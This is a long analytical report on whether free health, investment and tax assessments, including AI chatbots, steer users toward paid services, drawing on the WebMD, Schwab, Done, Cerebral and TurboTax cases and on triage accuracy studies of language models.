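In 2010, the US health information site WebMD had a free depression test with ten yes-or-no questions. Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Cymbalta, paid for it. CBS News' *WebMD's Depression Test Has Only One (Sponsored) Answer* reported that people who answered "no" to every question, including one about frequent thoughts of death, still read that they "may be at risk for major depression".

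The article's title is a little unfair, because the result did vary. People who answered "no" throughout saw the heading "Lower Risk" above that sentence, while people with enough "yes" answers saw "Higher Risk". The page also disclosed Lilly's funding and carried a Cymbalta ad. A careful reader could therefore learn that the risk was comparatively low and that Lilly had paid for the test.

Only the heading depended on the answers. The sentence below it was the same whatever the answers, so it gave no information about the person, and nobody could prove it wrong. If one in a hundred people who answer "no" to every question turns out to be depressed, it is true that all hundred "may be at risk". In that case, stating a 1% chance would have been just as true and much less likely to send anyone to a doctor, whom a patient has to see before getting Cymbalta. Because the test gave no percentage,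 nobody could check its calibration.

It is unclear who chose the wording or why. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, objected after a television commercial encouraged viewers to take the test. According to Policy & Medicine's *Letters from Grassley*, he asked WebMD for its contracts and communications about the test, including any with Lilly, by March 4, 2010. A WebMD spokeswoman told Dow Jones that the company's internal process ensured its editorial independence.

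Ordinary caution could also explain the wording. A publisher has good reason not to tell a stranger that they are not at risk of depression, and the same result told people with recurring thoughts of death or suicide to call a doctor. The wording might have been approved by a sponsor that wanted more patients or by a lawyer who wanted fewer lawsuits. The output alone cannot show which motive mattered, but the papers that Grassley requested could have.

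Anyone could check the test by answering "no" ten times, without access to WebMD's files. Checking a chatbot this way takes more work because its wording can change from one conversation to the next.

### The cash in Schwab's robo-adviser

In 2015, the US brokerage Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser, which is a program that selects and manages investments according to a client's goals, time horizon and risk tolerance. Clients paid no advisory fee, but the program kept part of every portfolio in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

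The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged three Schwab subsidiaries in June 2022 with misleading robo-adviser clients about the cash held in their portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, but its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk.

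Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee and kept between 6% and 29.4% of client portfolios in cash. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022) reports the SEC's finding that Schwab set the cash share to guarantee itself a minimum revenue and make up for the missing fee. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

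In a hypothetical example, a $50,000 portfolio holds 10% in cash. If the bank earns two percentage points more on the cash than it pays the client, Schwab makes $100 a year, the same as a 0.2% advisory fee would bring in. If the cash pays 1% and the other investments return 6%, the client gives up $250 to avoid that $100 fee. In a year when the other investments lose 10%, holding cash saves the client $550. Because cash can be a sensible holding, it is harder for a client to tell why the program holds so much of it.

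The subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in past gains and interest and a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, Charles Schwab defended cash as a key part of any sound investment strategy. It said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in exchange for holding some of their money in cash, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue. It also noted that the SEC's order acknowledged Schwab had addressed the matter years earlier.

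Schwab's defense has some force, since free advice has to be paid for somehow and a client who understands the arrangement may well prefer it to a fee. The SEC's case was about what Schwab told its clients, and the settlement did not end the practice. *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program* still listed the cash holding as a required feature in June 2026. The cash then paid 3.21%, a rate tied to the yield on one of Schwab's money market funds. Schwab now discloses that it earns income from the cash and that holding cash lowers returns in some market conditions.

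Inderst and Ottaviani's model of naive customers predicts this kind of pricing, with free advice and a less visible charge elsewhere. The SEC's findings also cover the advice itself, specifically how much cash the program recommended. If Schwab needed a minimum revenue from each portfolio, the program had to recommend enough cash to produce it, however the client answered. An operator of a free AI assessment could set a referral threshold the same way, starting with the number of paid visits it needs each month.

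### Done: a free quiz before a paid subscription

The other three companies all gave something away, but only Done Global, a California company, sold the services of its own doctors. It charged a monthly subscription for online diagnosis and treatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), mostly with Adderall and other stimulants.

US law normally requires at least one in-person examination before a clinician prescribes controlled substances over the internet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) explains that the government made an exception during the Covid-19 pandemic, as long as each prescription still had a legitimate medical purpose.

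The telehealth company Done used a free assessment to find customers. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, found Done ads that offered "a free 1-minute assessment" and others that promoted treatment for nearly $200 in the first month and $79 a month after that. Two people, one with ADHD and one without, tried the service for Good Morning America. Each filled in a two-and-a-half-minute questionnaire before arranging a telehealth visit.

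In November 2025, a jury convicted Ruthia He, founder of the digital health company Done, and David Brody, its clinical president, of illegally distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. On July 7, 2026, the court sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million. The IRS, whose criminal investigators worked on the case, summarizes it in *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026). Done spent over $40 million on social media ads that deceived people into believing they had ADHD. It capped first visits at half the length of a typical examination and pressured clinicians to prescribe stimulants to patients they did not believe had ADHD. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not comply.

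After the first visit, Done tried to provide as little care as possible. An automatic refill feature sent clinicians a monthly message saying that the patient wanted a refill, and some patients went years without seeing anyone. Brody prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 members he had never evaluated. According to the IRS, prosecutors alleged in the 2024 charges that Done paid nothing for follow-up care and based clinicians' pay solely on how many patients received prescriptions.

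This is the pattern to expect from a business that sells memberships. An audit of only the free assessment would miss the neglect that began after people subscribed.

The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, calls this the first criminal case to charge telehealth executives with drug trafficking because of how they designed and operated their platform. In the firm's view, prosecutors can use subscriptions, automatic refills, clinicians' pay and limits on visits as evidence of intent. An AI assessment's settings might also serve as evidence of intent, even if nobody wrote an incriminating email.

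The IRS summary does not describe how the questionnaire was scored. Done could have passed nearly everyone on to a clinician, or its quiz could have been a fair screening test that sent users to a corrupt clinic. The convictions establish what happened in the clinic, and the prosecutors' account covers the advertising, but neither includes the threshold for passing the free assessment that users took between the two.

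Done rejected the charges in 2024. In a statement quoted in California Insider's *California Telehealth Providers Arrested in Alleged $100 Million Fraud Scheme*, it said it had made mental health care accessible to tens of thousands of Americans and would support its clinicians' independent judgment. A grand jury indicted the company itself in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*. The charges against the company are allegations, separate from the two convictions.

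### Cerebral: a target for prescriptions

Cerebral, another US telehealth company, sold monthly subscriptions for therapy, medication or both. It is a less direct match than Done because the facts it admitted do not include a free assessment, but they show in unusual detail what happened when managers gave clinicians a numerical target.

Cerebral's chief executive believed patients who got a prescription stayed subscribed longer. According to the agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), in 2021 the chief executive ordered the company to raise the share of medication-plan patients who received a prescription after their first 30-minute visit to 95%. The target did not depend on whether patients needed a drug. Some of the company's leaders knew the target had no basis in the medical literature and could encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

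Managers called clinicians to discuss their individual prescribing rates, gave some of them disciplinary flags and, from January 2022, offered bonuses to supervisors whose teams prescribed more. These measures did not raise the overall rate, which fell from about 91% in March 2021 to about 83% in December and did not rise after that. Some clinicians questioned whether the target amounted to "pill pushing", and managers had to reduce the pressure because of the objections.

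Cerebral began a second, more effective campaign after finding that retention was 5% to 8% higher among ADHD patients on controlled drugs such as Adderall than among those on other ADHD medication. It emailed clinicians to flag patients whose only diagnosis was ADHD and who had no stimulant prescription, and asked them to consider changing the treatment or correcting the diagnosis. The company estimated that 240 of the 800 patients flagged in one month received prescriptions they would not otherwise have had.

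Some of those 240 patients may have benefited. The agreement acknowledges that stimulants are generally the first treatment for most adults in that group, and a reminder about standard treatment can improve care. But Cerebral chose this reminder at least partly because it kept people subscribed, and it probably would not have run the same campaign if patients on the other drugs had stayed longer.

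The two campaigns suggest that clinicians can resist a commercial target, at least when no medical argument supports it. An operator can lower a referral threshold in software without persuading any clinicians, so automated assessments could be easier to tune for income than the doctors they refer people to, although this is an inference from a single company.

Before the settlement, a Cerebral spokesperson said the company encouraged clinicians "to not rush to a diagnosis", according to WHYY's *How mental health apps revealed problems in diagnosing ADHD*. In November 2024, Cerebral accepted the prosecutors' account and avoided prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* reports that prosecutors deferred a further fine of $2.9 million because the company could not afford it. Cerebral had dismissed its chief executive in May 2022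 and stopped prescribing controlled drugs that October. The agreement runs for 30 months, until May 2027, unless prosecutors extend it.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Prosecuted companies are an unrepresentative sample. Investigators had strong reasons to pursue Practice Fusion, Done and Cerebral, because opioids and stimulants are addictive and tightly regulated. A needless $39 visit for a sore throat would attract much less attention, even if a company sold a million of them. It is also impossible to count the operators that considered a similar arrangement and rejected it.

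The files also overrepresent deliberate schemes. Practice Fusion's employees wrote down the projected return, and Cerebral's managers put their target in internal documents. An assessment that drifted through A/B tests could be just as biased, but the company's emails would show no intent to bias it. None of the five cases involves under-referral to save money.

Practice Fusion, WebMD and Schwab all made the choices at issue before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their software followed fixed rules, so an investigator could point to a menu, a sentence or a percentage. In a language model, the equivalent setting might be a line in the operator's instructions, or it might be spread through the training rather than set in one place.

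These cases also only loosely resemble routing users toward paid human help. Practice Fusion steered doctors toward a drug, and Schwab steered savers toward deposits at its own bank. WebMD's test did point people toward a doctor, but its sponsor's interest was in the prescription. Done comes closest to Doctronic or Amazon because it offered a free assessment and then sold access to its own clinicians, but the published evidence doesn't show how it scored that assessment.

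## Health tools: accuracy tests and usage data

Court files document the internal workings of a handful of companies. Accuracy tests cover many more tools but examine only their output. Researchers give a tool medical cases with agreed answers and record where it would send each patient. These tests can establish that a tool refers too many people, but they reveal much less about why, because tools not tied to a clinic also refer too many.

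### How a vignette test counts errors

A vignette is a written test case with an agreed correct answer. It might describe a 24-year-old who has had a sore throat and a slight fever for three days but can still eat and drink. Doctors choose the right level of care, usually on a scale from staying at home to going to an emergency room. Testers count an over-triage if the tool recommends a higher level than the doctors chose, and an under-triage if it recommends a lower one.

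Over-triage and under-triage rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. A tool can't over-triage an emergency or under-triage someone who should stay at home, because those are the top and bottom of the scale. If a tool tells everyone to book a doctor's appointment, its over-triage rate is 80% on a test where 80 of 100 vignettes describe people who should stay at home and 20 describe people who need an appointment. With the proportions reversed, the same tool's rate is 20%.

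An accuracy test must measure both missed cases and unneeded visits to distinguish a low referral threshold from poor medical judgment. A low threshold reduces missed cases but adds unneeded visits, while poor judgment produces many of both. If an operator has lowered the threshold to sell visits, its tool should rarely miss anyone who needs one.

The triage levels a tool offers also matter. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, an audit from before ChatGPT, tested 22 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. Five of them, including K Health and WebMD, sorted people only into emergency and nonemergency care, with no self-care option. K Health sells visits with doctors, so it could benefit from leaving that option out, but WebMD and Everyday Health, which are publishers, left it out as well.

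### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its ChatGPT feature for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later and published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as lab values and vital signs. The team entered each of the 60 versions 16 times, which produced 960 responses. Across these entries, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient repeated someone else's mistaken view of the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance.

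The prompt required one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians set the correct answers. They accepted only one answer for half of the vignettes and two adjacent answers for the other half.

In cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the urgency scale, with 93.0% accuracy on cases that could wait weeks for a doctor. It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) to cases that could be managed at home, mostly a scheduled visit and never the emergency room. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency room.

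Over-triage depended mostly on whether the prompt included test results. In home-care cases, the rate was 95.3% when the prompt gave only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when it also gave test results. Given only the symptoms of the sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor in 13 of 16 responses and mentioned checking for strep. It never recommended one once the prompt included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count. It over-triaged bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult most often, recommending a doctor in 31 of 32 responses. The study's supplement lists this as a home-care case, though many doctors would probably want to see that patient too.

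ChatGPT Health wrongly sent both people who could have stayed at home and people who needed an emergency room to an ordinary doctor. When the physicians accepted either the emergency room or a visit within 48 hours, it chose the visit 72.7% of the time. This pattern would benefit a clinic that sells appointments, but OpenAI had none to sell and did not start showing ads in ChatGPT until the month after the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest instead that extreme cases may be scarce in the training data, so the model favors intermediate levels of urgency.

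The emergency figure is weakly supported because it comes from only four vignettes. They cover two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer objected that 960 responses overstated the size of the test, since changing patient characteristics such as race and sex barely affected the answers. The home-care figure also comes from only four scenarios.

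OpenAI replied in the British doctors' magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Bilal Naved, one of the study's authors, is co-founder and chief product officer of Clearstep, which supplies triage software to hospitals, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *Bilal Naved, PhD*. Clearstep stands to benefit when a general chatbot scores poorly, but the team published every vignette and response, so others can check the work.

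### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) took up that offer in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran one variant of each of the 60 vignettes through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing only the wording of the case or the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

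With the original prompt, the six models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time, close to ChatGPT Health's 80.0% on the same 60 vignettes. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's own words, the models scored 78.7% if they could answer freely and 84.4% if they had to reply with a single letter.

Results changed far more for the four emergency vignettes. The models under-triaged them 17% of the time with the original prompt. With a rewritten message, they did so 50% of the time when they answered in prose and 21% when they had to answer with a letter. Every under-triaged prose answer advised seeing a doctor soon, and the advice was typically conditional. For the diabetic patient, the models usually advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency room if the readings were high or impossible to get. Two language models that served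 as judges had to assign this advice to one of four levels, and they often chose "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample considered such advice appropriate.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they now say this does not hold in general. They also warn that the models gave a new answer in each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They declare no competing interests.

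In 60% of the prose answers, the models made more urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A test that forces the model to answer with a letter discards that wording. Its scores therefore don't measure over-referral caused by framing, since two assistants could score the same even if one describes the warning signs in a way that sends many more patients to a clinic.

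The symptom-only cases are the full cases with the test results deleted and the correct answers left unchanged. Fraile Navarro and colleagues raise this as a problem for the emergency vignettes, but it affects the home-care ones at least as much. For the sore throat case, the correct answer remained "monitor at home" even without the negative strep test in the prompt. A recommendation to get tested then counts as over-triage, though a sensible doctor might well make it. Part of the 95.3% therefore reflects disagreement about the right answer. The reviewing doctor's own choices support this, since they fell within the study's accepted range on only six of 15 disputed answers.

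### The same models with real users

Vignettes also leave out the patient, who has to describe the problem and then decide what to do with the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where they would seek help, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants either to consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine. Three-quarters of the answers came from the chatbot users.

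When tested alone, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and clearly worse at naming relevant conditions.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they also made several other suggestions, and users often picked the wrong ones. When two users described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in nearly the same words, one chatbot reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

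The most important finding for the question of over-referral is that people in every group, including the control group, tended to choose too little care. A chatbot that over-triages in tests therefore won't necessarily cause too many visits, because users may ignore its advice or not tell it enough to trigger a warning. The shortfall in care also gives an operator a defensible reason to make the chatbot's wording more forceful. If people with a brain hemorrhage are staying at home, stronger wording could save some of them, but it would also sell visits to many others.

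All three models are now old. Newer ones may be better at getting a patient's full story, but the more recent tests suggest they still don't ask enough questions.

### Models with nothing to sell

In a KFF survey, 41% of people who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) cite this figure in *CARE-BENCH*, a test of how language models handle that decision as information arrives. They rebuilt 500 cases from real medical conversations and other sources, and divided each into up to three stages. At each stage, the right response is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, an ordinary visit or urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 stages, once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

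The table gives two error rates for six of the models. Missed care is the share of cases needing a professional in which the model did not recommend one. Unnecessary care is the share of cases not needing a professional in which the model recommended one.

| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
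|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 6.8% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 59.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47.3% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |

The two Gemini models come from the same company but are at opposite ends of the table. The test involved no referral payments, so a tenfold difference in unnecessary care can evidently arise from how a company builds a model. However, a limit on answer length may have cut short about 9% of all responses and distorted some of the comparisons.

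The added instruction increased unnecessary care in nine of the 11 models and reduced missed care in ten, as a lower referral threshold would. In Mistral Large 3, this harmless-looking instruction raised unnecessary care from 16.3% to 43.1%. A hospital's safety team could write it in good faith, but a sales manager who had seen these results could also write it to increase sales.

The term "unnecessary" needs a qualification, because at 74 of the 123 stages in that category the model should have asked another question, and some of those patients turned out to need a doctor at the next stage. Even with the instruction, the models asked for the missing information at only 33.5% of the stages that called for it. The most common mistake was to recommend an ordinary visit straight away, which would benefit a company that sells such visits even if it had not trained the model to do this.

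*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians in judging whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The strongest model, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of physicians slightly more often than an individual physician did (91.7% against 90.5%). But most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

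The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the patients' messages in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, or with the patient's gender changed or removed. Unnecessary recommendations became more common. In cases where the rewriting did not change the physicians' majority verdict, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. Worried people presumably write in a more emotional tone, and they are probably the easiest to sell a visit to. If so, an untuned model may already over-refer some of the users who are most willing to pay.

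Heavy over-triage can be avoided. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 566 short notes like those nurses write on telephone advice lines. On its own, the model over-triaged 44% of them. The researchers then had it answer the questions in the nurses' own guideline one at a time, and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a level of care. Over-triage fell to at most 2%.

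The test favors the guideline system, because the guideline's publisher wrote each note to test a particular question in the guideline. The researchers also work for a company that develops software with the guideline's owner. Still, the result suggests that an operator can reduce over-triage. A company could profit by leaving the problem alone, and a decision not to fix it produces even less written evidence of wrongdoing than a decision to lower a threshold.

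Results for similar models vary widely between tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 over-triaged in 5.3% of its responses to questions about breathing problems and under-triaged in 4.7%. In the test by Hua and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had an unnecessary-care rate of at least 43.1%. The two tests use different cases, scales and definitions, so neither number is the model's true rate of over-referral.

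### Why over-triage doesn't prove a motive

Fear of missing an emergency is enough to cause over-triage, so over-triage alone doesn't show that a company is trying to generate business. Suppose a visit is worth $10,000 to someone with a dangerous illness and costs everyone else $50 in money and time. By the formula for an assessment that serves only the user, the tool should then recommend a visit when the chance of dangerous illness is above about 0.5%. Of the people just above that threshold, about 199 in 200 don't need the visit, but a conscientious doctor would send them anyway. Liability also encourages over-triage.

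Deamant (2025), in *Health and Economic Impacts of AI Symptom Checkers*, reviewed nine studies of real users and likewise notes that over-triage may occur because programmers put safety first. In two studies of emergency room patients, doctors judged that the symptom checker Ada over-triaged between a quarter and a half of cases and under-triaged roughly 9% to 14%. When researchers gave patients' data from Ada to an early version of ChatGPT, it over-triaged none of the cases but under-triaged 41%, and under-triage is the more dangerous error for a patient with chest pain.

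Missing information can produce over-triage even at a sensible threshold. In the earlier example of a hundred identical sore throats, a 5% threshold sent everyone to a doctor because the symptoms could not show which eight people needed a prescription. With a perfect test result for each person, the same threshold would send only those eight. ChatGPT Health's recommendations for the sore throat changed in much the same way when the prompt included the negative strep test.

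Tools that aren't tuned for referrals also over-triage often, so finding that a particular tool over-triages is only weak evidence that its operator tuned it that way. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that a company tuned its assessment for referrals. If 95% of tuned tools and 90% of untuned ones over-triage, learning that this one does raises the estimate to about 21%.

A low rate of unnecessary recommendations doesn't show that an operator has left the advice unbiased either. A company might start with a model that recommends unnecessary care in 15% of cases, tune it for bookings until the figure reaches 30%, and still have a lower rate than a competitor whose untuned model does so in 60%. Comparing one commercial tool with one public tool would also be weak evidence, because the tools would differ in more than their payment model. To show that the operator's income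 affects the advice, a test would have to change only that income and find that the advice changed. None of the tests described here varied the operator's income.

### What operators publish about live use

Unlike outside testers, operators have records of where the assessment sent people and what they did next. The most detailed account comes from Reliant Medical Group, a practice with 20 sites in Massachusetts, which put a symptom checker from the software company Infermedica into its patient portal. *Using AI-based virtual triage to improve acuity-level alignment of patient care seeking* (Gellert, Garber and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 8,088 sessions from January 2022 to June 2023. Its authors worked for Infermedica, Reliant and Optum, Reliant's parent company, so none of them was disinterested. They state that Infermedica builds its engine to err toward over-triage.

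Before each session, patients said what they planned to do, and Reliant's records showed what they did afterward. Of these patients, 47.2% planned an in-person or video visit, but 34.7% had one. The share who messaged or phoned a clinician was 36.3%, compared with 17.2% who had planned to. Self-care was the plan for 34.8% and the outcome for 26.7%. So the practice had fewer expensive visits than patients had planned, which was one of its aims, but more people contacted it. The study had no control group, and some patients would have changed their minds without the software.

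The software recommended more care than the patient had planned in 1,906 sessions and less in 1,841. Patients followed the advice in 1,815 of the sessions where it recommended more care, but in only 992 of those where it recommended less. If this pattern holds generally, even an assessment that errs equally in both directions will increase the use of doctors, because people take warnings more seriously than reassurance.

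The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because the paper's follow-through rates cover only 3,747 of the 5,475 sessions in which the advice differed from the patient's plan. If patients in the other 1,728 sessions all ignored advice to seek more care, the follow-through rate for such advice would drop from 95% to about 50%, slightly below the 54% for advice to seek less care.

Mount Sinai in New York has a symptom checker called Check Symptoms & Get Care, which it developed with Clearstep. Mount Sinai says the program gives each user a personalized list of telehealth or in-person options. Naved told the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ) how people typically use it. Someone with a fever and a sore throat searches the web, sees an ad for the symptom checker and answers 10 to 14 questions. If the program recommends a visit, it shows open appointments with the health system's own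 doctors.

About 22,000 patients completed a session between mid-2023 and mid-2024. According to AHCJ's summary of a paper by Naved and colleagues, the program recommended primary care to 36% of them, telemedicine to 27%, the emergency room to 18%, urgent care to 7%, an ambulance to 4%, a specialist to 4%, and home care to 2%, or roughly 440 people.

Mount Sinai's program recommended self-care to only 2% of users, while more than a quarter of Reliant's patients ended up looking after themselves. Commercial incentives could explain the difference, since Mount Sinai's program leads to a booking page and Reliant wanted to reduce the cost of visits. But Reliant's figure counts what patients did, while Mount Sinai's counts what the program recommended. The engines and the users also differ. Mount Sinai's program sent more than a fifth of people to an emergency room or called for an ambulance,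 whereas only 2.4% of Reliant's patients went to an emergency room. People who click on a hospital's ad may be sicker, or more determined to see someone, than patients who are already logged in to their own practice's portal.

Some evidence also supports Mount Sinai's recommendations. Clinicians who received the same information agreed with the program in 88% to 96% of cases. Of the patients who already had a plan, 62% had aimed for too little care, in the authors' judgment, and the program advised many others to seek less. The program draws on telephone guidelines that nurses use across the United States, and Barton Schmitt, who co-wrote them, helped build it. If it follows those guidelines strictly, nobody can lower the threshold for care just because the clinic has empty slots. Mount Sinai could still decide which appointments people see first, however, and the main account of the program's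 performance comes from the co-founder of the company that supplies it.

Naved told AHCJ that the most useful criticism comes from patients whom the program sends to primary care. They complain, as he put it, "My mom could have told me I needed to go see a doctor". He responds that the program has by then ruled out an emergency, which users can't see. He and his colleagues are working on a gauge that would rise or fall with each reply to show the patient how urgent the problem seems. The gauge might help patients understand the advice, but if it rose with every symptom, it would also be an effective way to sell appointments.

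AHCJ's article doesn't give the number of those patients who booked or paid. In a promotional account of another customer, a large group of clinics in Illinois, Clearstep reports that 21% of the triage results that linked to scheduling led to a booked appointment, 43% of the patients who booked were new to the group, and online bookings brought in ten times what the group had spent. Clearstep presents these figures, and the product's ability to keep patients within its clients' health systems, as proof that the product works.

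If a clinic lowered its referral threshold so that 1,000 people were told to "see a doctor" instead of "stay at home", and they booked at the same 21% rate, it would gain 210 appointments, whether or not patients needed them. Amazon's figure is the share of virtual visits that start in Health AI, which is more than half. The share of Health AI chats that end in a paid visit can't be calculated from that figure alone, and could be 2% or 40%.

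Because of marketing figures like these, Deamant left company reports out of the review, having found that symptom checker companies had sponsored or written much of that literature. The remaining peer-reviewed studies contained little about what users did after receiving the advice and nothing about what it cost them. Infermedica may be best placed to provide the missing data. It offers the same engine to the public on Symptomate, a free site that has handled more than 17 million sessions, and to medical practices such as Reliant. If identical symptoms led to different advice on the two services, the engine itself would probably not be the cause.

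## Legal, tax and investment tools: what the public record shows

Companies that run health assessments rarely publish how many users go on to pay. Intuit, which makes the US tax software TurboTax, tells its investors more, because human help now brings in over half of TurboTax's revenue.

### TurboTax and the upgrade to a human expert

TurboTax users can file a simple return for free, pay for software that handles more complicated returns, or pay more for TurboTax Live, in which a human expert helps with the return or takes it over. Intuit uses the term "do-it-yourself (DIY) customers" for people who file without an expert.

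TurboTax users do most of the work before they pay. "You don't pay until the very end," Keela Robison, a vice president at TurboTax, told Quartz. In the appeals court opinion *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, Jones (2026) explains that anyone can start a return in the Free Edition, and that the website prompts people who enter disqualifying information to upgrade before they file. Mortgage deductions, unemployment income and education expenses have disqualified people in the past.

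Advising a user to bring in an expert requires a judgment about whether they need one, while the prompt to buy paid software depends on what the free version covers. Someone with two jobs and some freelance income might manage alone or might miss a deduction worth $2,000, so the advice involves a guess. In its remarks to investors, Intuit doesn't say how high the estimated chance that an expert would help must be before the software offers one.

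Intuit reported that TurboTax revenue rose 7% to $5.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, and that revenue from TurboTax Live rose 37% and made up 53% of the total. By those figures, the rest of TurboTax's revenue fell by about 14%, presumably in part because DIY customers moved to Live. Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026) calls DIY "an important funnel" into expert help and attributes more than three-quarters of Live's customer additions to customers upgrading from DIY.

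That is a large flow from software to paid experts, but calculating a conversion rate would require the number of DIY customers who saw an offer of expert help. The flow also doesn't show that the offers were unjustified. Intuit's explanation is that customers value a human who reviews the return, signs it and takes responsibility for it, and many people would pay for that without being prompted.

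Morgan Stanley estimated, according to the Miami Herald, that Intuit would gain about $44 million in revenue for every 1% of paying DIY customers who moved to Full Service, in which an expert prepares the return. If there were 20 million such customers, that would be $220 for each person who moved. If $100 of that remained after paying the expert, the formula for an operator's referral threshold implies that the threshold would fall by 10 percentage points when needed help is worth $1,000 before its costs, and by one point when it is worth $10,000. This assumes that the operator values a user's dollar as highly as its own. The advice would therefore be most distorted for people with ordinary returns, because help is worth less to them.

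Customers can see prices, however, which has limited what Intuit can do. It told investors in August that its DIY business had long raised revenue per customer through pricing and upgrades, that it had lost customers to cheaper rivals, and that price was now the main reason people left. In its *Third-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), Intuit said the pressure was among DIY filers who earn less than $50,000 a year. It now plans to charge DIY customers less at first and expects fewer of them to upgrade to Live in the coming year. Expert help is a credence good, so price competition does less to prevent its sale to customers who don't need it.

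Intuit hopes to make up the lost revenue partly through Credit Karma, its service that matches people with credit cards and loans. Customers who use both products bring in about twice as much revenue as those who use one. That gives Intuit less reason to sell them an expert's help, but it also gives the company a reason to have the same assistant recommend a loan.

### TurboTax inside ChatGPT

General chatbots now also direct users to human experts. OpenAI (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Intuit in November 2025, and logged-in US users of ChatGPT, including those on the Free plan, can now use a TurboTax app. The app estimates a refund with Intuit's calculator and lets users schedule a session with a local tax expert. Intuit describes the scheduling function as "converting questions into expert-led actions in TurboTax" and says that expert help gives customers accuracy and confidence.

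In May, Intuit told investors that customers "buy confidence, not code" and spend at least seven times as much on accounting and tax experts as on software alone. If customers are paying for confidence, a user who feels unsure about a return is more likely to buy expert help than one who feels sure, even if their returns are identical. An assistant could create that doubt by saying something true, such as that many people in the user's position miss deductions. Intuit's descriptions of the app don't include the text users see when it offers an expert, so they don't show whether the app does anything like this.

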